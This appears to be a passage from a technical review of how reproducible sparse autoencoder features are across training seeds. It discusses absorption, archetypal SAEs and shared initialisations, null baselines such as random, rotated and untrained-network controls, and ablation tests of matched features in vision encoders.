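A small calculation shows how two runs can both be wrong in different ways. Suppose $p$ occurs alone in 30% of inputs, $c$ alone in 20% and both in 20%, and a TopK SAE with two features may use one at a time:

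| Dictionary | Average error |
|---|---|
| True: $p$ and $c$ | 0.200 |
| $p$, and a feature 32 degrees from $c$ towards $p$ | 0.076 |
| $c$, and a feature 27 degrees from $p$ towards $c$ | 0.100 |

The second dictionary is the unique global optimum, so runs that optimized perfectly would all agree on it, as with k-means. The third is a local optimum where some seeds could end up. If one run found the second dictionary and another found the third, their features would match with cosines of 0.89 and 0.85. Both are above the 0.7 threshold, so the runs would be counted as agreeing fully, even though they are wrong in different ways.

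The type of SAE probably matters too. As with massive activations, the L1 penalty leaves only one best dictionary for the inputs $p$ and $p + c$. A TopK SAE that can use two features at a time, however, can reconstruct both inputs exactly with $\{p,\ c\}$, the absorption dictionary or many others. If other features compete for those two slots, absorption frees one and is favoured again, and Chanin and colleagues did find absorption in TopK SAEs. L1 features were more stable on GPT-2, which fits this explanation, but nobody has measured how many of the recurring features were absorbed ones.

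With exact reconstruction, absorbing $c$ reduces the average loss by about $0.59\lambda$ times the share of inputs that contain $c$. Absorbing a specific feature present in one input in a thousand therefore reduces the loss a thousand times as much as absorbing one present in one in a million. If training more reliably learns the absorptions that reduce the loss most, the errors most likely to recur involve common features, which also agree best between runs.

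## Archetypal SAEs: agreement inherited from a shared starting point

Runs can learn the same features because the objective favours them. They can also agree simply because they started from the same dictionary and did not move far from it. The clearest example of this is the archetypal SAE, a design that seemed to have solved instability.

### Features built from averages of the data

The features of an ordinary SAE can point anywhere, including in directions where there are no data. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, proposed keeping each one close to a weighted average of data points. Averaging over hundreds of millions of activation vectors would be impractical, so they first ran k-means and kept 32,000 cluster centres $c_j$, called centroids. The direction of feature $i$ is then

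$$a_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,c_j + \Lambda_i, \qquad w_{ij} \geq 0, \quad \sum_j w_{ij} = 1, \quad \|\Lambda_i\| \leq \delta$$

Training adjusts the weights $w_{ij}$ and a small correction $\Lambda_i$, while the centroids stay fixed. The version with the correction is the relaxed archetypal SAE.

Fel and colleagues trained each type of SAE four times on DINOv2, changing only the seed. Their stability score is essentially PW-MCC.

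| SAE on DINOv2 | Agreement between runs (higher is better) | Variance explained (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.542 | 89.5% |
| Standard (L1) | 0.710 | 83.9% |
| Relaxed archetypal | 0.927 | 89.3% |

The archetypal SAE seemed to make features agree much more between training runs, with almost no loss in reconstruction quality. Fel and colleagues attribute the increased agreement to the constraint, which anchors the features to the data.

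But it is hard to see how the constraint alone could do this. Suppose the data have a mean of zero, as they do after the standardisation that the paper describes. Each centroid is the mean of the $n_j$ points in its cluster, so the centroids average to zero as well when weighted by cluster size:

$$\sum_j \frac{n_j}{n}\,c_j = 0$$

All these weights are positive, so zero lies strictly inside the region of allowed averages. If the centroids span the whole space, a short enough vector in any direction is an allowed average. The SAE can compensate for short vectors with larger strengths, which the TopK loss doesn't penalise. Every ordinary TopK SAE therefore has an archetypal equivalent that gives the same reconstructions, so the constraint doesn't rule out any of the dictionaries that different seeds might find.

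### Identical dictionaries before training

The published code suggests another explanation. It starts training with $w_{ii} = 1$, all other weights at zero and no correction, so feature 1 begins at centroid 1, feature 2 at centroid 2, and so on. Every run uses the same centroids, so the dictionaries are identical before the first training step, as Brzozowski and Chung (2026) point out in *Ablating Archetypes*. A new seed changes the encoder's starting weights and the order of the data, but the directions that the stability score compares start out the same.

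Brzozowski and Chung distinguish stability, where runs agree at the end of training, from stabilization, where runs with different starting points move towards each other. Only stabilization is evidence that the data determine the result.

They tested the explanation on DINOv2 activations for images of rabbits, using the example code that Fel and colleagues released, and on one layer of Pythia 160M. Their score is a distance, equal to 1 minus the mean matched cosine, so here a lower score means closer agreement.

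| SAE | DINOv2: distance (lower is better) | DINOv2: R² (higher is better) | Pythia: distance (lower is better) | Pythia: R² (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, random starts | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| Archetypal, constraint removed | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |
| Plain, started from the centroids | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

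R² is the share of variance explained. Removing the constraint made the runs agree more. The last two rows match exactly because they describe the same computation in two ways, so they count as one experiment. Still, it shows that a plain SAE with a shared start can reach high agreement without the constraint.

The runs in the lower three rows began at a distance of zero, so their final distance measures how far they drifted apart. The archetypal runs drifted furthest. On Pythia, they ended only slightly closer together than plain SAEs that started from unrelated random weights, and they explained much less of the variance.

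Brzozowski and Chung also gave archetypal SAEs random starting weights and trained them on Pythia for 50 million tokens. The average distance from each feature to its nearest neighbour in the other run fell from about 0.88, roughly what unrelated directions would give, to 0.35. For plain SAEs it fell to 0.17. The constraint therefore did not help separate runs converge, at least within that amount of training.

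They attribute the worse reconstruction to the constraint, which leaves fewer dictionaries to choose from. But on centred data the constraint excludes no direction, so slower training is a likelier cause. It would also explain the slower convergence. Brzozowski and Chung accept that longer training might change the ranking. They used only default settings, one class of images and one layer of one language model. Fel and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply.

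The rebuttal concerns only stability, and Fel and colleagues had other evidence for their method. In one test, they made collages of four objects, such as gems, gave each SAE as many features as there were kinds of object, and measured how accurately the best single feature detected each kind. On DINOv2, the relaxed archetypal SAE scored 0.945, TopK 0.814 and k-means alone 0.768. The centroids alone do not explain the high score, but a plain SAE started from them might do as well as the archetypal one. Brzozowski and Chung did not test this, and they leave open whether the method has benefits besides stability.

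### An offset that raises every cosine

In their rebuttal, Brzozowski and Chung also identify a flaw in the metric. Activation vectors often have a mean far from zero, and centroids computed from the raw vectors all include that mean, so they point in roughly the same direction. The average cosine between different centroids was 0.362 on Pythia and 0.298 on DINOv2. After Brzozowski and Chung subtracted the mean, both averages were close to zero.

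If the common offset makes up a share $m$ of each vector's squared length, and the remaining parts have a cosine of $c$, the measured cosine is

$$m + (1-m)\,c$$

With $m = 0.362$, two vectors with nothing else in common have a cosine of 0.36. A pair passes the usual threshold of 0.7 when the parts that distinguish them have a cosine of only 0.53.

Standardising the data would prevent this, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public notebook or the software library, so it is unclear whether the flaw affected the published scores. Any effect would be limited, because the original paper reports a stable rank of 5.89 for the archetypal dictionary. No single direction, including a common offset, can therefore account for more than 17% (1/5.89) of the features' total squared length. Removing an offset of that size would lower a score of 0.927 only to about 0.91. The shared start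 is therefore the more serious problem, and Brzozowski and Chung say that their main conclusion doesn't depend on the metric.

### Two more cases of a shared start

Gemma Scope is a public collection of SAEs for the layers of Google's Gemma 2 models. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the collection was initialised with the same seed. This affects *Mechanistic Permutability*, which matched features across Gemma 2 layers by comparing SAE weights, without using any data. The paper reported that the matches captured how features evolve through the model.

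Features with the same index in two layers began training with the same weights. Neighbouring layers also have similar activations, because each layer adds its output to its input. Two features could therefore stay close to their shared starting point and look like one feature that persists from layer to layer. Paulo and Belrose think the positive results probably depend on the shared seed. Counting how many matched features have the same index would be a simple way to check. If the starting weights were unrelated, about one match per pair of dictionaries would have the same index by chance, whatever the dictionaries' size.

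In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) studied PaliGemma 2, a model that answers questions about images and uses Gemma 2 as its language component. They trained SAEs twice on eight of its layers, varying "only the seed and the data ordering". Features with the same index in the two runs had a mean cosine similarity of 0.93, and over 99.5% of features had their best match at their own index.

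This kind of agreement can't arise from independent starts, because the order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary. Batra and colleagues started both runs from Gemma Scope weights and then continued training. When they trained SAEs from random weights for another model, the features no longer matched those of the original dictionary by index.

Batra and colleagues deliberately started both runs from the same dictionary. They wanted to see which features of the language model change when it learns to process images, so they needed each feature to keep its place. Their result shows that this retraining is repeatable, but not that someone who started from a different dictionary would find the same features. Any absorbed feature in Gemma Scope could also pass into both runs.

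It is even uncertain what the new data contributed. If each run kept a cosine of 0.96 with its starting direction and the two runs moved independently, the expected cosine between them would be $0.96^2$, or about 0.92. To find out whether the data moved both runs in the same direction, researchers would have to subtract the starting direction from each feature and compare what remains.

### Training for agreement

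Some researchers try to increase agreement through the training objective. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* describes an earlier method, Mutual Feature Regularization, that trains several SAEs in parallel and rewards them for learning similar features. The method is motivated by the usual inference that features which recur across SAEs are more likely to be real. But the SAEs are also rewarded for sharing artefacts, so agreement between SAEs trained together is no longer evidence that their features are real. A researcher would need to compare them with a group trained separately.

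Weight regularization is less direct, since the loss does not mention other runs. It adds a penalty on the size of the SAE's own weights:

$$\lambda_w\left(\|W_{enc}\|^2 + \|W_{dec}\|^2\right)$$

In the language-model experiments, every decoder column had length 1, so the second term was constant and the penalty affected only the encoder. Across three seeds of a TopK SAE on Pythia 70M, the share of live features that met the strict matching rule rose from under 2% to about 35%.

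Most of the dictionary's features died in the process, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 alive at 40 active features per input. The number of strictly shared features therefore rose from at most about 330 to about 600. The looser share, based on decoder cosine alone, rose from just under 10% to about 50%. If this percentage is also of live features, the number of features with a counterpart by this looser measure fell from about 1,600 to about 850.

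The paper also reports that the regularized SAE's features were better at steering the model's text. The researchers added features to the model's activations as it wrote, and a language model judged whether the text had moved towards the concept in each feature's description. The success rate rose from 6.3% (57 of 900 attempts) to 13.0% (72 of 555) with the regularized SAE. It had fewer attempts because the researchers did not test the 115 of its 300 sampled features that had no valid description. Counting those as failures would lower its success rate to 8.0% (72 of 900), and a difference that small could easily be chance. This is the harshest way to count, but it shows how much of the gain depends on leaving out features without valid descriptions.

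Interpretability scores stayed about the same. Their correlation with how successfully features steer rose from 0.06 to 0.14, which is still weak. Regularized SAEs were often among the best on a set of standard benchmarks.

Much of this might come from the smaller dictionary, since Paulo and Belrose found that smaller SAEs agree more. The obvious control is an ordinary SAE with about 1,700 features. The researchers did not train one, but they suspect it would learn largely the same features. Without that control, we can't rule out that the penalty only chooses a dictionary size automatically.

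### What a report of seed stability has to disclose

"A different seed" meant different things in these studies. Brzozowski and Chung checked the code of Song and colleagues and found that their runs all saw the data in the same order, which makes the contrast with the archetypal experiments complete:

| Study | Starting directions | Data order | Data sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Different | Same | Same |
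| Song and colleagues | Different | Same | Same |
| Fel and colleagues, archetypal SAEs | Same | Different | Same |
| Batra and colleagues | Same | Different | Same |

A report should describe the starting weights of the encoder and decoder separately, along with anything computed or loaded before training, such as centroids or an earlier SAE. It should also give the agreement between runs before the first training step. A final cosine similarity of 0.93 between runs is strong evidence of convergence if they began near 0.1, but no evidence if they began at 1.

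Runs that see the data in the same order are probably easier to match, so a report should state whether the order was shared. Comparing runs with different data orders but the same starting weights shows only how far training noise moves a dictionary from its starting point.

Training on a new sample of data shows whether the features depend on the particular texts or images in the training set. Fel and colleagues saw similar instability in ordinary SAEs when they changed 5–10% of the data. The most informative test of an archetypal SAE would compute new centroids for every run, from a fresh sample and with a new k-means seed, so that the runs share neither starting directions nor anchor points.

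## Chance agreement and untrained networks

Even two runs with unrelated starting weights will have an agreement score above zero by chance. Matching pairs each feature with the most similar of thousands of candidates, and even if the candidates are random, the best one will always look slightly similar. An agreement score therefore needs to be compared with a null baseline, the score that runs would get if there were no structure of the kind claimed.

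### The best match among random directions

Let $a$ be a feature of length 1 in $d$ dimensions and $b$ a random direction. Their cosine averages 0. Its variance is $1/d$, because the squared cosines of $b$ with $d$ perpendicular axes add up to 1. When $d$ is large, the cosine roughly follows a bell curve, and the chance that it exceeds $t$ is at most about $e^{-dt^2/2}$. If another run's dictionary consisted of $F$ random directions, the expected number above $t$ would be at most

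$$F\,e^{-dt^2/2}, \qquad \text{which falls to 1 at} \qquad t = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln F}{d}}$$

The formula gives 0.16 for the GPT-2 dictionaries of Gerasimov and colleagues, which have 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. It slightly overestimates the value, and a more exact calculation gives about 0.14.

The formula fails when there are only a few dimensions. Song and colleagues' simplest synthetic test had 16 directions in 8 dimensions, for which the formula gives 0.83. Under the exact distribution, one random direction in 16 has an absolute cosine above 0.64 with a given feature, so 0.64 is a typical best match by chance. One-to-one matching gives a somewhat lower value because two features can't be matched to the same direction.

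| Comparison | Dimensions | Candidates | Typical best match by chance | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned with true features, matched test | 8 | 16 | 0.64 | 0.97 (TopK), 0.63 (L1) |
| Two runs, 800 true features in groups | 20 | 80 | 0.53 | 0.62 to 0.67 |
| Learned with true features, same data | 20 | 800 | 0.66 | 0.74 |

The L1 SAE's score of 0.63 in the matched test is close to what random directions would score. In the test with 800 true features, accuracy looks better than agreement between runs, but each learned feature could be matched to ten times as many true features as features from the other run. Each score is only about a quarter of the way from its own chance level to 1.

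Chance agreement raises the average cosine between dictionaries but not the count of shared features. In 768 dimensions, the chance that two random directions have a cosine above 0.7 is less than $10^{-80}$, so random dictionaries would share no features. The chance level for cosines still helps identify features that have no counterpart. The Supreme Court feature that Paulo and Belrose describe had a cosine of 0.10 with its assigned partner, which is lower than the best of 32,768 random directions would usually reach. An early replication on the forum LessWrong, *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers*, found many features with best-match cosines between 0.25 and 0.4, which is about what random directions would give in that network's 128 dimensions.

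### Reconstruction settles before features agree

*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares every agreement score with the score for random dictionaries. With limited training on a stored set of activations, reconstruction could look finished while the similarity between runs was still within 1.5% of the random level. If that level were 0.16, the runs would score about 0.162. Longer training increased agreement between feature directions, but agreement on when features fire and what they do lagged behind.

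In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu followed the same process in a small transformer trained on arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20, but the average best-match cosine kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at 0.73, 2.44 times the random level.

Ratios like this are hard to compare across networks. On Pythia 410M, agreement reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the random level, which sounds better. But that network has 1,024 dimensions, and with the dictionary sizes Liu used, the random level would be below 0.14. The agreement itself was therefore at most about 0.65, lower than on the arithmetic network. A fairer scale subtracts the chance level $c$ from the score $s$ and divides by the room that is left:

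$$\frac{s - c}{1 - c}$$

On this scale the arithmetic network's 0.73 becomes 0.61.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, report something that may explain the delay. After 5% of training, one of their SAEs already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, while most of its features had barely moved from their random starting directions. After 10%, many features still had a cosine of about 0.8 with their starting directions. Suppose two features in different runs have each kept a cosine of 0.8 with perpendicular starting directions $s_1$ and $s_2$, and have moved towards the same new direction $y$:

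$$(0.8\,s_1 + 0.6\,y)\cdot(0.8\,s_2 + 0.6\,y) = 0.36$$

They have learned exactly the same thing, but their cosine is only half the usual threshold.

An auditor who compares SAEs too early will discard features that would have recurred with more training. Lim and colleagues considered only features that matched in both of the other runs or in neither, and found that the share matching in both rose from 15% after 50 million training tokens to 76% after a billion.

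High agreement early in training can be misleading too. When Liu reset dead features during training, agreement jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10, then fell below that of runs without resets. Liu attributes the spike to the training procedure. This may be because resets often point dead features at inputs the SAE reconstructs badly, and runs that see the same data would share many of those inputs.

### Rotating the partner dictionary

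Features in real dictionaries are spread unevenly, with some directions crowded and others nearly empty. Two uneven dictionaries might match better or worse by chance than two even ones. Lim and colleagues controlled for this by multiplying the partner dictionary by a random orthogonal matrix, which rotates all its features together. The rotation preserves the angles between its features but destroys any correspondence with the other run.

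No feature had a cosine above 0.7 with any feature in the rotated dictionary. To test their finding that crowded features recur more often, Lim and colleagues then labelled the features with the highest cosines to the rotated dictionary as stable, keeping the share of stable features the same as before. Crowding predicted these labels no better than guessing (AUROC 0.501). So having more neighbours to match does not by itself explain why crowded features recur more often.

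Rotation can also test whether a score measures correspondence at all. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) applies this test to linear CKA, a popular score for the similarity of two networks' representations. Randomly rotating a proposed mapping between the networks made its predictions worse than useless, but CKA stayed the same because its formula doesn't involve the mapping. An acceptance rule based partly on CKA accepted 12 of 20 meaningless mappings between Pythia representations. Decoder cosines change under rotation, so they pass this test.

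A rotated dictionary no longer fits the data. If activations vary mostly in a few dimensions, both original dictionaries may concentrate in those dimensions, and rotating one turns it away from them. The baseline for chance agreement then comes out too low.

### Data with the same covariance

The size of this effect follows from the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the activations. For random directions drawn from a bell-shaped cloud with that covariance, the variance of the cosine is roughly $1/d_{\text{eff}}$ instead of $1/d$, where

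$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma)^2}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2)}$$

Here $\operatorname{tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and $d_{\text{eff}}$ equals $d$ when the data vary equally in every direction. With 16,384 candidates, the chance level rises from 0.16 to about 0.44 if $d_{\text{eff}}$ is 100, and to about 0.62 if it is 50. In GPT-2's middle layer, where massive activations put 97% of the variance in one direction, $d_{\text{eff}}$ is barely above 1, and most features would have a random partner above 0.7. The baseline would be informative only if researchers first removed that direction.

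These random directions don't account for how training uses the data's covariance. The control suggested for the fifteen-category taxonomy would include this effect by training SAEs from several seeds on artificial data drawn from a single Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the real data. Agreement between these SAEs would estimate how often features recur because of the mean and covariance alone.

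### SAEs trained on untrained networks

In the most favourable test of agreement between seeds, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs with their usual settings on a GPT-2 whose weights were still random. They call this a "dead-salmon" baseline, after a brain-imaging study that found apparent activity in a dead fish. On the trained GPT-2, many features were stable across a wide range of matching thresholds. On the random one, the stable share collapsed and most features were unstable.

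Automatic descriptions were much less useful for detecting the problem than agreement between runs. Even for the random network, they could predict very accurately which texts would activate a feature, so a standard interpretability score could miss the problem.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, had already found this weakness in the descriptions. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several randomised versions of each. A language model then judged from each feature's description whether marked words in a text activated the feature. The scores for trained and randomised networks overlapped for the largest model, but the randomised networks scored lower for the smallest. The scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave a word a new random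 vector each time it appeared.

The control suggests why random networks yield features that people can describe. If a word always enters the network as the same vector, random layers don't erase its identity. Suppose the input is $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, a sparse sum of directions plus noise. After multiplication by any weight matrix $W$, it is

$$Wx = (WD)\,z + W\varepsilon$$

which is still a sparse sum with the same code $z$. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random nonlinear layers make data look sparser than it was, and leave open which effect matters more. In the randomised networks, features tended to respond to one or a few specific words at every depth. In the trained networks, later layers had features that responded to a wider range of words.

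An untrained network therefore contains some simple but real structure, which makes the collapse in agreement harder to interpret. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, and an untrained copy gives each one an unrelated random vector. A dictionary of 16,384 features can't give every token its own direction, so dictionaries trained from different seeds may cover different tokens. Some of the unstable features could then be accurate. Repeating the experiment with more features than tokens would test this.

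The choice of random weights may matter too. Heap and colleagues compared Pythia's actual starting weights with weights redrawn at random to have the same mean and variance as the trained ones. The redrawn networks resembled the trained network more closely on several measures. They would be a stricter control for agreement, since the size of the weights could no longer explain a difference in agreement between trained and random networks.

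Even so, the collapse is good evidence that the text and the architecture alone don't make features recur in this set-up. The features could recur because GPT-2 learned them individually, or because training shaped the covariance of its activations or the way it arranges general and specific concepts.

### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues used a trained language model and randomised part of the SAE instead. They began with synthetic data to check whether an SAE that reconstructs its data well has found the true features. The data had 3,200 true features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and the SAEs had the correct dictionary size and sparsity. Some true features were thousands of times more common than others, as seems true of language models.

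All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the true features and the other three recovered only 7 to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common ones. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while BatchTopK found only 3 of the 3,200 with a cosine above 0.8, despite explaining about 67% of the variance. Korznikov and colleagues did not measure agreement between seeds in this test. If reruns of each of the three weaker types also disagreed, measuring agreement would have revealed a failure that was not visible from the explained variance.

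For real activations they built three baselines. A frozen decoder keeps its random directions throughout training, a frozen encoder keeps its random weights for deciding when features fire, and a soft-frozen decoder can move each direction only as far as a cosine of 0.8 with its start. The results for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2 2B, with 160 active features, were:

| SAE | Variance explained | Predicting a concept from one feature | Editing facts |
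|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The editing test changes one fact about a subject, such as the country a city is in, and checks whether other facts stay the same. Descriptions of features scored 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. Across all the models and layers, the fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and were significantly better at prediction in 21 and at editing in 20.

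The soft-frozen decoder could have learned a good deal in training, so it is less random than it sounds. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any starting direction having a cosine of 0.8 with a given true feature is below $10^{-315}$. But each feature only has to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its own starting direction, so one that starts at right angles to a true feature can tilt until their cosine is 0.6. With a tighter limit of 0.95, that cosine can reach only 0.31. The editing score under this limit was still 0.681, so the criticism of the editing test mostly holds.

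The fully frozen decoder is the clearest example of why agreement is worth checking. Even with evenly spread random directions, it scored 0.669 at predicting concepts, but two copies with different seeds would agree only at a chance level of about 0.1. Two copies with the same seed would agree perfectly, so the check works only when the starting directions differ. The version in the table drew its directions from a distribution with the same covariance as the activations, so its chance level could be much higher.

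Random parts don't do well on every task. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) uses SAE features to match equivalent symbols between different sources, such as libraries of formal mathematics. Replacing the encoder with a random one of the same size and nearly the same average sparsity did not reproduce the results. The control wasn't perfectly matched, because a typical input activated far fewer of the random encoder's features than the average suggests. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict against SAEs themselves.

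### Ranking the baselines

A method that ignored its data and returned the same 16,384 directions every time would have an agreement of 1. That is far above the level for random directions or a rotated partner, so comparing it with those two baselines would not detect the problem. Retraining on artificial data or on an untrained network would, because agreement would still be 1.

A model can pass a test without containing any information about the system it represents. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* describes a test of whether a simplified model of a physical system can predict its own future. A model that maps every state to zero does this perfectly, and it passed the test for 124 of 129 chaotic systems.

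| Baseline | What it preserves | Explanation of agreement it can rule out | Needs new SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | Number of features and dimensions | Luck among many candidates | No |
| Rotated partner | Also the angles within each dictionary | Luck helped by crowding | No |
| Gaussian data with matched covariance | Mean and overall spread of the activations | The shape of a single bell-shaped cloud, or the method itself | Yes |
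| Untrained network | Text and architecture | Structure that needs no learning, or the method itself | Yes |

The rotated partner is a stricter version of the random baseline and takes almost no extra work, so there is little reason to use random directions alone. The two baselines that need new SAEs are harder to rank, because the Gaussian data keep the learned covariance but lose the sparse structure of text, while the untrained network keeps much of that structure but loses the covariance. I would rank the Gaussian data first for small dictionaries, such as the fifteen-category taxonomy, where covariance is the main rival explanation. For large dictionaries, the untrained network has already produced a striking result, and the Gaussian test would show how much of the remaining agreement comes from covariance.

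An absorbed feature can pass all four tests. Absorption depends on one concept occurring only with another, and a Gaussian cloud or an untrained network may not contain that relationship in the form the trained network learned. Beating a null baseline is also weak evidence that a feature has a causal role. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* reports that, in SAEs trained on Pythia, a test based on which words activate a feature rejected all 16 null features, but ablation supported only 45% of the features the test accepted.

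## Matched features whose removal has different effects

Two features can point in the same direction and still be active on different inputs. Decoder cosine doesn't measure that difference, so removing two matched features may have different effects on a network's output. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) uses a toy model to argue that even if every learned direction matches a true feature, the match is a correlation, and a causal claim needs an intervention.

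### The output test

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, carried out such an intervention on matched features from different seeds. The study used vision encoders, which cut an image into patches and hold one vector per patch at every layer. Li trained SAEs on one layer and tested each pair of features in four steps:

1. Multiply the first feature's direction by its strength on each vector of the layer, and subtract the result. This is the ablation.
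2. Run the later layers and record the change $\delta$ in the encoder's final vectors.
3. Ablate the feature's one-to-one match in another seed's SAE, with that SAE's own encoder setting the strength, and record the change $\delta'$.
4. Compare the two changes over the same 500 images:

$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \|\delta' - \delta\|^2}{\sum \|\delta\|^2}$$

A pair passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25, meaning the difference between the two changes is at most half as long as the first change. A match scores 1 if removing it does nothing. If removing it has the right effect at half the size, it scores 0.25 and just passes.

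Li ran the test in three settings, two on DINOv2 and one on SigLIP, an encoder trained to match images with text. Each setting had five SAEs, and the seed determined their starting weights and the order of their data. Li sampled 128 features from each SAE and matched each one to a feature in each of the other four, which gives 2,560 pairs per setting.

| Setting | Features per SAE | Pairs that pass | Pairs with encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7 | Share of those that pass |
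|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 304 (12%) | 512 | 59% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,057 (41%) | 1,338 | 79% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 1,790 (70%) | 2,016 | 89% |

Every pair that passed had both cosines above 0.7. The pairs in the fourth column nearly meet Paulo and Belrose's strict rule for shared features, yet in 11% to 41% of them, removing one feature changed the output in a noticeably different way from removing the other.

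The choice of 0.25 as the bound doesn't affect the order of the settings. With a bound of 0.5, the pass rates are 16%, 46% and 75%. The rates may depend more on the SAEs. Those at DINOv2 layer 6 had 552 features active on a typical vector, compared with 76 in the smaller dictionary at layer 11. All the SAEs were trained on only 4,000 images, with at least 80 passes through them.

Some features passed much more consistently than others. At DINOv2 layer 6, 50 of the 640 sampled features (8%) passed with their matches in all four other SAEs. If every feature had the same 12% chance of passing with each match, only about 0.02% would have passed with all four.

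### Controls

| Control | Fixed in advance | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match in an SAE whose directions stay random | Yes | 0 of 3,200 | 0 of 3,200 | 0 of 3,200 |
| Match in an SAE trained on Gaussian vectors | Yes | Not trained | 0 of 2,560 | 1 of 2,560 |
| Matches shuffled among trained features | No | 0 of 1,536 | 0 of 1,536 | 0 of 1,536 |

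The Gaussian vectors had the same covariance as the real ones. If covariance alone determined which features carry over, an SAE trained on these vectors should have found many of the same features, but it found almost none. This control differs from the Gaussian baseline suggested for the fifteen-category taxonomy. Li matched real features with Gaussian ones, so the result doesn't show how often two Gaussian SAEs would agree with each other. Li also did not run this control at DINOv2 layer 6, where the pass rate was lowest and the most layers follow an edit.

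Decoder directions alone can be very misleading. Li copied each SAE and moved the encoder weights between features while leaving every decoder direction in place. Each feature then had a match with a decoder cosine of 1, which would give a perfect PW-MCC, but none of the 640 pairs passed in any setting.

### Why similar directions are not enough

The vectors that two features add at the edited layer depend on their directions and on their codes, the lists of their strengths on every patch. Li compares those vectors with the same formula as the output test and calls the result the layer error. Because decoder directions have length 1, it simplifies to

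$$\text{layer error} = 1 + r^2 - 2\,r\,c\,\rho$$

Here $c$ is the decoder cosine, $\rho$ is the cosine between the two codes, and $r$ is the length of the match's code divided by the length of the first feature's. Take two pairs with equally long codes ($r = 1$) and a decoder cosine of 0.95:

| Code cosine $\rho$ | Layer error | Below 0.25? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | $2 - 2 \times 0.95 \times 0.95 = 0.195$ | Yes |
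| 0.60 | $2 - 2 \times 0.95 \times 0.60 = 0.86$ | No |

Comparing directions can't distinguish these pairs. In the second pair, the two features are often active on different patches, and removing one in place of the other would be little better than removing nothing.

The formula also shows why the usual threshold is too loose for this purpose. For given $c$ and $\rho$, the smallest possible error is $1 - (c\rho)^2$, which occurs when $r = c\rho$. The error can be as low as 0.25 only if $c\rho$ is at least 0.87. Two features with a decoder cosine of 0.7 have a layer error of at least 0.51, even if they are always active together. If the code cosine is about 0.90, like the median correlation Lim and colleagues found for stable features, the decoder cosine must be at least 0.96 for the error to fall below 0.25.

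PW-MCC uses absolute cosines, so it also counts two features as matched when they point in opposite directions. With $c = -0.95$, $\rho = 0.95$ and $r = 1$, the layer error is 3.8. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* describes a model in which the measured effect of steering was exactly zero until the researchers kept track of the sign.

### Predictions fixed in advance and added later

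Before measuring the three settings, Li fixed the bound of 0.25, the first two controls, a rule for predicting passes from cosines, and three comparisons. Li developed the test on a fourth setting, DINOv2 layer 11 with 6,144 features, and left that setting out of the comparisons.

In the first comparison, the pass rate for matched pairs had to exceed the rate for control pairs by more than 10 percentage points. It did in every setting, though only narrowly at DINOv2 layer 6, where the pass rate was 11.9%.

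In the second, Li asked whether the output test adds any information beyond the cosines. The cosine rule predicts that a pair will pass the output test if its decoder cosine is at least 0.96 and its encoder cosine is at least 0.71. Li measured how often this rule agreed with the output test, and how often the output test agreed with itself on two halves of the images. To show that the output test adds information, the second rate had to exceed the first by a set margin in at least one setting. It cleared that margin at DINOv2 layer 6 by one pair in 2,560, and the result did not repeat on new images.

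The cosine rule was wrong on only 57 to 86 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, so the cosines are better evidence than one might conclude from the pass rates. An auditor who requires a decoder cosine of 0.96 and also checks the encoder would seldom accept a pair that fails.

The third comparison was meant to show whether matched features from different seeds that have the same effect when removed also mean the same thing to people. Li named features after the objects they respond to, but more than nine in ten features could not be named from the image collection's labels, so the comparison was impossible.

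Li added the layer error after seeing these results. Predicting a pass when this error is at most 0.25 gave 23 to 34 wrong predictions per setting. Its advantage over the cosine rule held up on new images and on a second sample of features, so it is less likely to be a product of hindsight. Code cosine alone did nearly as well on the new images, with 41 to 57 errors. The ratio of code lengths alone gave 328 to 1,102 errors. Besides direction, the most important factor was therefore when the features were active.

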